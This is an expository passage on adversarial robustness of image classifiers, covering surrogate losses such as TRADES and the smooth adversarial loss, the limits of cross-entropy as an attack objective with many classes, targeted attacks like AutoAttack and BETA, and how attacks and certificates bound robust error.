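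However, the bound compares the robust error with the lowest standard error, not with the lowest robust error. In the striped example, the lowest standard error is 0% and the lowest robust error is 50%, so the right-hand side can never be less than 0.5. A bound of this form doesn't establish that minimising the right-hand side minimises the robust error. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* that, for linear classifiers with weights of length 1, TRADES can fail to minimise the robust error even if one of the classifiers has a robust error of zero.

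Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with PGD does about as well as TRADES when both are stopped early. TRADES had initially seemed far better, because Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, while the defences in an earlier survey had robust errors of at least about 53%. But this result depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping had a robust error of 42.3% on the same type of network and under the same 20-step attack.

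### Smooth adversarial losses

Awasthi and colleagues replace the robust loss with a different upper bound, which they call a smooth adversarial loss. Suppose φ never increases with the margin and its slope is never steeper than ν. If an attack lowers the margin from m to m*, the loss can rise by at most ν(m − m*), so

φ(m*) ≤ φ(m) + ν(m − m*).

With m* as the worst-case margin, the right-hand side is the two-class smooth adversarial loss. For the logistic loss with natural logarithms, ν = 1 is large enough.

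| Margin | Worst-case margin | Robust logistic loss | Smooth adversarial loss, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1.313 | 3.127 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.007 | 1.002 |

The second example is safe from attack, so the robust logistic loss is close to zero on it. The smooth loss still penalises the drop in margin. For a linear classifier, the drop is ε‖w‖q for every example, so the smooth loss is the ordinary logistic loss plus νε‖w‖q. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this norm penalty, which is added outside the loss, with adversarial training.

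With more than two classes, the method sums a loss over the differences between the true class's score and each other class's score. It then adds ν times the largest change, in ℓ2 norm, that a perturbation within the ball can make to the vector of these differences. PGD searches for this change.

The guarantee concerns a given class of classifiers, such as networks of a certain size. It has the form

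excess robust error ≤ average smooth loss − lowest average robust margin loss + M₁ − M₂.

The robust margin loss here is a multi-class loss related to the ρ-margin loss from the previous section, and "lowest" means lowest within the hypothesis class. M₁ measures how much lower the average robust margin loss could be if the best classifier were chosen separately for every input, and M₂ measures the same for the robust 0-1 loss.

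If some classifier in the class has both zero robust error and zero robust margin loss, the added and subtracted terms are all zero, and the guarantee is only that the robust error is at most the average smooth loss. The bound with ln 2 has the same form, so this result alone doesn't show that the smooth loss is a better surrogate than the robust logistic loss.

Awasthi and colleagues consider zero robust error a realistic assumption because networks can reach 100% robust accuracy when trained on the training and test images together. But a large network can memorise a finite set of images, so this result doesn't establish that the underlying classes are separable. Without such assumptions, guarantees are hard to obtain. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) finds that for most classes of classifiers in use, no informative bound of this type exists for convex losses maximised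 over the ball.

The experiments compare the smooth loss with Gowal and colleagues' (2020) version of TRADES, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and without extra data. They measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.34% | 57.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | smooth | 86.63% | 57.46% |
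| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.56% | 29.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | smooth | 62.25% | 30.63% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 93.03% | 57.84% |
| SVHN | smooth | 94.31% | 58.08% |

The smooth loss improves accuracy on unaltered images by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points and robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. On SVHN, the robust gain is about 12 of the 5,000 images tested, and the results vary by about 0.15 points between training runs. The robust gains were larger under a 40-step PGD attack, at 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on SVHN, but most of that advantage disappeared under the stronger test used for the figures above.

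The experiments also depart slightly from the theory by using the square of the change in scores. The square is smaller than the change itself whenever the change is below 1, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover the loss that Awasthi and colleagues minimised.

### What has lowered the robust error on CIFAR-10

Experiments by Rice and colleagues and by Awasthi and colleagues show roughly how much each change helps. All figures are for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but the networks and attacks differ between rows.

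| Change | Robust error before | Robust error after |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early, plain PGD training | 51.4% | 43.2% |
| Adding 500,000 images, with early stopping | 46.7% | 40.2% |
| Growing the network from 28 to 70 layers and widening it, with TRADES | 44.8% | 43.0% |
| Replacing TRADES with the smooth loss | 43.0% | 42.5% |

Early stopping and extra data each lowered the error by more than six percentage points, whereas the new loss lowered it by less than half a point. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) still describes adversarial training as one of the most effective defences. The improvements it lists include training on extra images generated by diffusion models and perturbing the weights as well as the images during training.

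Robust accuracy remains well below accuracy on unaltered images. The gap was 41.5 percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017 and 29.2 points for the largest CIFAR-10 network trained with the smooth loss in 2023. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* argues that the robustness achieved so far is insufficient because the attacker maximises the same surrogate that training minimises.

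By 2024, the most robust network on record, which Bartoldson and colleagues attacked, had a robust accuracy of 73.7% on CIFAR-10. This was about 16 points higher than the best network trained with the smooth loss, but more than 20 points lower than the 95.2% that an ordinary network had reached on unaltered images in 2017. Excluding the attacked images that the group judged invalid would reduce the robust error from 26.3% to about 20.5%.

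## With more than two classes, does the highest cross-entropy mark a misclassification?

With more than two classes, the point with the highest cross-entropy is not necessarily misclassified. In the two-class case, the exact maximum of the logistic loss is always an error if the ball contains one. With three or more classes, whether a point is misclassified also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability, so the exact maximum of cross-entropy can be a correctly classified point even when the ball contains an error elsewhere.

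### Between ln 2 and ln K

Let K be the number of classes. If the classifier is wrong, some other class is at least as probable as the true one. The true class then has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the cross-entropy is above ln K, the true class has a probability below 1/K. The other K − 1 classes then have an average probability above 1/K, so at least one of them is more probable than the true class, and the classifier is wrong. Between ln 2 and ln K, the cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is right.

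For ten classes, this interval runs from 0.693 to 2.303, and both of the following cases lie inside it:

| Probability of the true class | Other classes | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.098 each | 2.12 | right |
| 0.49 | 0.51 for one, 0 for the rest | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first case and so misses the misclassification. The upper end of the interval rises to 4.61 for 100 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. With two classes, both ends are ln 2, which is why maximising cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss is exact there.

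The size of the problem follows from the scores. Write Dⱼ for the score of wrong class j minus the score of the true class. Then

cross-entropy = ln(1 + Σ e^(Dⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes.

The prediction depends only on the largest of these differences, D, whereas every wrong class adds to the cross-entropy. The sum lies between e^D and (K − 1)e^D, so

ln(1 + e^D) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e^D).

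Setting D = 0 gives ln 2 and ln K again. The inequalities also limit which errors the attacker can miss. Let D* be the largest value of D in the ball and D′ its value where the cross-entropy is highest. The cross-entropy there is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(D′)) and at least ln(1 + e^(D*)), so D′ is at least D* − ln(K − 1). With ten classes, ln(K − 1) is about 2.20. If a wrong class leads by 2.20 or more anywhere in the ball, the point with the highest cross-entropy is therefore also misclassified, so an exact search for that point can miss errors only when every lead in the ball is smaller.

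### A classifier with an error that cross-entropy misses

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, by Robey, Latorre and colleagues, gives an example with three classes and two features. The class scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, which equal 1, 0 and 0 at the original input (0, −1). The true class is the first, and the attacker can move the input by at most 0.8 in ℓ2 norm.

| | Highest cross-entropy | Largest score difference |
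|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input | (0, −0.2) | (0.57, −0.43) |
| Scores | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 |
| Largest wrong score minus true score | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| Prediction | right | wrong |

Raising x₂ lowers the true class's score and helps both wrong classes equally. Changing x₁ helps one wrong class and hurts the other. An attacker can get a high cross-entropy by keeping both wrong classes' scores close to the true class's score, even if neither exceeds it, but misclassification requires only one of them to exceed it.

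The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all three scores changes no predictions, but it moves the maximum of the cross-entropy to near (0.48, −0.36), where the classifier is wrong. Multiplying the scores by c reduces the possible shortfall, measured in the original scores, from ln(K − 1) to ln(K − 1)/c. With perfect arithmetic, a large enough scale would make cross-entropy as good a guide as the score difference, but on a computer, a large scale causes a different failure.

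### Searching one wrong class at a time

The remedy is to maximise the largest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. For each of the K − 1 wrong classes j, one can find the point xⱼ of the ball where Dⱼ is largest, and then keep the xⱼ with the highest Dⱼ(xⱼ).

If each maximum is exact, this method finds an error whenever the ball contains one. Suppose the classifier is wrong at some point x° in the ball. Then some wrong class k scores at least as high as the true class there, so Dₖ(x°) ≥ 0. Since xₖ maximises Dₖ over the ball, Dₖ(xₖ) ≥ Dₖ(x°) ≥ 0. Class k therefore scores at least as high as the true class at xₖ too, so xₖ is an error if ties count as mistakes. If all the maxima are negative, the true class scores highest everywhere in the ball.

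The proof holds for any classifier, but it assumes that the maxima can be computed. For ReLU networks, computing them is as hard as deciding whether the ball contains an error, so practical attacks approximate each maximum with gradient steps.

The idea goes back to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They looked for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen wrong label, and compared seven objectives for the search. The best was the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the chosen class, with negative values replaced by zero. They ranked cross-entropy last, although it always succeeded in their MNIST results. With randomly chosen target classes and their preferred way of keeping pixel values valid, the changes it found had an average ℓ2 norm of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the best objective. Three of the other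 objectives failed on a large share of the images.

Carlini and Wagner also ran the search against every wrong class and reported the easiest one. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general attack called MultiTargeted and explained why the separate searches help. On a linear classifier, each Dⱼ is linear, so following its gradient leads to its maximum, but the largest of several linear functions can have several local maxima. In the paper's one-dimensional example, one wrong class gains on the true class as x falls and overtakes it at the left end of the ball. Another gains as x rises but never catches up. A search that follows whichever wrong class currently scores higher ends at the right end, where there is no error, from half of the starting points. Two random starts therefore find the error 75% of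 the time, while one search per wrong class always finds it.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Two random starts succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that an attack could break, and on 92.4% of those where only one wrong class could get the highest score. MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them. On trained networks, MultiTargeted's advantage depended on how nearly linear the scores were within the ball. It beat PGD on CIFAR-10, but on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, PGD lowered accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted only to 88.43% with the same number of gradient steps. That network's scores are far from linear, so more starting points helped more than separate targets.

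Robey and colleagues extended the argument from linear classifiers to arbitrary ones in 2023. Their theorem assumes the maxima have already been found, whereas Gowal and colleagues prove that gradient search reaches them on a linear classifier.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Cross-entropy can also fail because of limited numerical precision. Its gradient with respect to the input is the sum of the gradients of the differences Dⱼ, each multiplied by the probability of class j. If the network is extremely confident in the true class, all these probabilities are close to zero, and a computer may round them to exactly zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

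Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate how large the gap between the two highest scores must be for this to happen. The threshold is about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit, so the failure still occurs at higher precision, but only when the gap is larger.

An early defence called defensive distillation benefited from this effect. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. The network learns to produce correspondingly larger scores. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of these scores summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The defence had appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but attacks that used score differences succeeded on every image. In a shorter paper,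 *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they shrank the scores before applying softmax and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the images.

Later defences had the same weakness. Yu and Xu attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. The network classifies 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD, its robust accuracy was 79.1% with cross-entropy and 40.1% with the score difference. For most images, the gap between the network's two highest scores exceeds the threshold for 32-bit arithmetic.

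The score difference avoids the softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores, and an extreme scale could in principle disrupt that attack too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss ("logits" is another name for the scores):

DLR loss = (largest wrong score − true score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

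If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −1/4. It stays at −1/4 if we multiply every score by 1,000 or add the same number to all of them. The loss is positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the true one. A second version targets one chosen wrong class at a time.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined the new loss with other methods in AutoAttack, the standard test that several of the robust accuracies in the previous section come from. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

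- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it.

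An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks finds a misclassified point. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published defences, excluding those that make random choices when classifying. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one network, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. In the most extreme case, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left a network with 89.5% accuracy, while the targeted DLR attack left it with 0%. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four.

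An objective whose maximum is always an error may not give the strongest attack when the search is limited. Yu and Xu found networks on which cross-entropy did slightly better than the score difference. On one CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 51.6% with cross-entropy and 52.1% with the score difference. They argue that an attack loses useful information if it ignores most of the scores. Their own loss is cross-entropy with the scores rescaled at every step so that the two highest are about 1 apart, and it reduced accuracy on that network to 49.8% in the same number of steps. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that no single loss is reliable enough. In its experiments, switching between cross-entropy and a score-based loss within one run gave stronger attacks than either loss alone.

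### Attacking and training with BETA

Robey and colleagues call their version of the search BETA, for "best targeted attack". It takes gradient steps on each Dⱼ separately and returns the perturbation with the largest difference. They compared 30 steps of BETA with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. BETA's robust accuracies were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher, so it found at most about 17 fewer errors per 10,000 images than AutoAttack. It was also about five times faster on average.

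This is good evidence for targeting each wrong class, but not for BETA in particular. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, already part of AutoAttack, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks using the same number of steps.

BETA can also replace PGD in training. The attacker then maximises the score difference, while the weight update lowers the cross-entropy at the point the attacker found. These objectives differ, which is why the paper's title refers to a "non-zero-sum game". Robey and colleagues trained the same type of network with ten steps of each attack and measured its accuracy both when accuracy on held-out images was best and at the end of training.

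| Attack on the trained network | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | BETA training, best | BETA training, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 83.2% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 45.9% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 43.6% | 40.2% | 44.5% | 44.4% |
| Auto-PGD | 44.4% | 42.6% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

No attack in the table is strongest in every column, so the fairest comparison uses the lowest accuracy under attack in each column. By that measure, BETA training leads by only 0.7 points at the best checkpoint, which is the one early stopping would keep, and by 4.7 points at the last. Its main benefit is that robust accuracy hardly falls late in training, whereas the PGD-trained network shows the usual robust overfitting.

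Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. BETA searches the ball nine times per image, so ten-step training needs about 90 gradient computations where PGD needs 10. PGD training with nine searches per image would show how much of the benefit comes from the more thorough search. Testing a two-class problem would also help, since cross-entropy is already the right objective for the attacker there. If overfitting persisted, the wrong objective could not be its only cause.

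### Does the surrogate void all guarantees?

The abstract of *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* claims that replacing the error with a surrogate "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This claim is based on the objection that maximising an upper bound on the error may not produce a misclassification, which is correct for the three-class example. A correct prediction at the point with the highest cross-entropy therefore doesn't prove that every point in the ball is classified correctly.

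The maximum cross-entropy still bounds the robust error, even if the points that attain it are classified correctly. Every misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the earlier bound, the average robust loss divided by ln 2, holds for any number of classes. For a single image, an exact maximum below ln 2 proves that the ball contains no error, and one above ln K proves that it does. The claim in the abstract is therefore too strong. It holds for what an attack on the cross-entropy can detect when the maximum lies between those values, but not for what a low exact maximum implies.

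BETA's objective also gives an upper bound on the robust 0-1 loss, and this bound never exceeds the one from the maximum cross-entropy. If the attacker finds the exact largest score difference, the resulting point is misclassified whenever the ball contains a misclassified point, so the cross-entropy there, divided by ln 2, is at least the robust 0-1 loss. In the three-class example, BETA's bound is 1.33 and the maximum cross-entropy bound is 1.40, but neither is informative because the loss is at most 1. Both guarantees require exact maxima, which neither PGD nor BETA provides for a neural network.

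### Attacks and certificates as two bounds

If an attack finds a misclassified point, the image is a robust error. If it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have failed. The share of images that an attack breaks is therefore a lower bound on the robust error for the test set, and a stronger attack can only raise the bound. The public leaderboard for TRADES started with an attack that broke 43.5% of the images on Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and MultiTargeted raised this to 46.9%.

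A certificate gives an upper bound on each Dⱼ in the ball, for example by carrying intervals through the network, and the image is safe if all these bounds are negative. The share of images not certified as safe is an upper bound on the robust error, since some of them may be safe too. If the best attack on an image reaches a largest difference of −0.3 and the certificate only excludes values above 0.2, the image remains undecided.

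The two bounds can be very close. Croce and Hein report both at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 for an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 to make certificates possible. AutoAttack broke 6.04% of the test images and the certificate covered 93.32%, so the robust error is between 6.04% and 6.68%, with only 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. Square Attack found almost all of the errors, while Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy broke only 4.68% of the images.

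Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that, on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, networks built for certification were still less robust than adversarially trained ones. Comparisons of the best networks therefore rely mostly on attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against it. On the images tested, a network's true robust accuracy can be lower than its listed accuracy but not higher.
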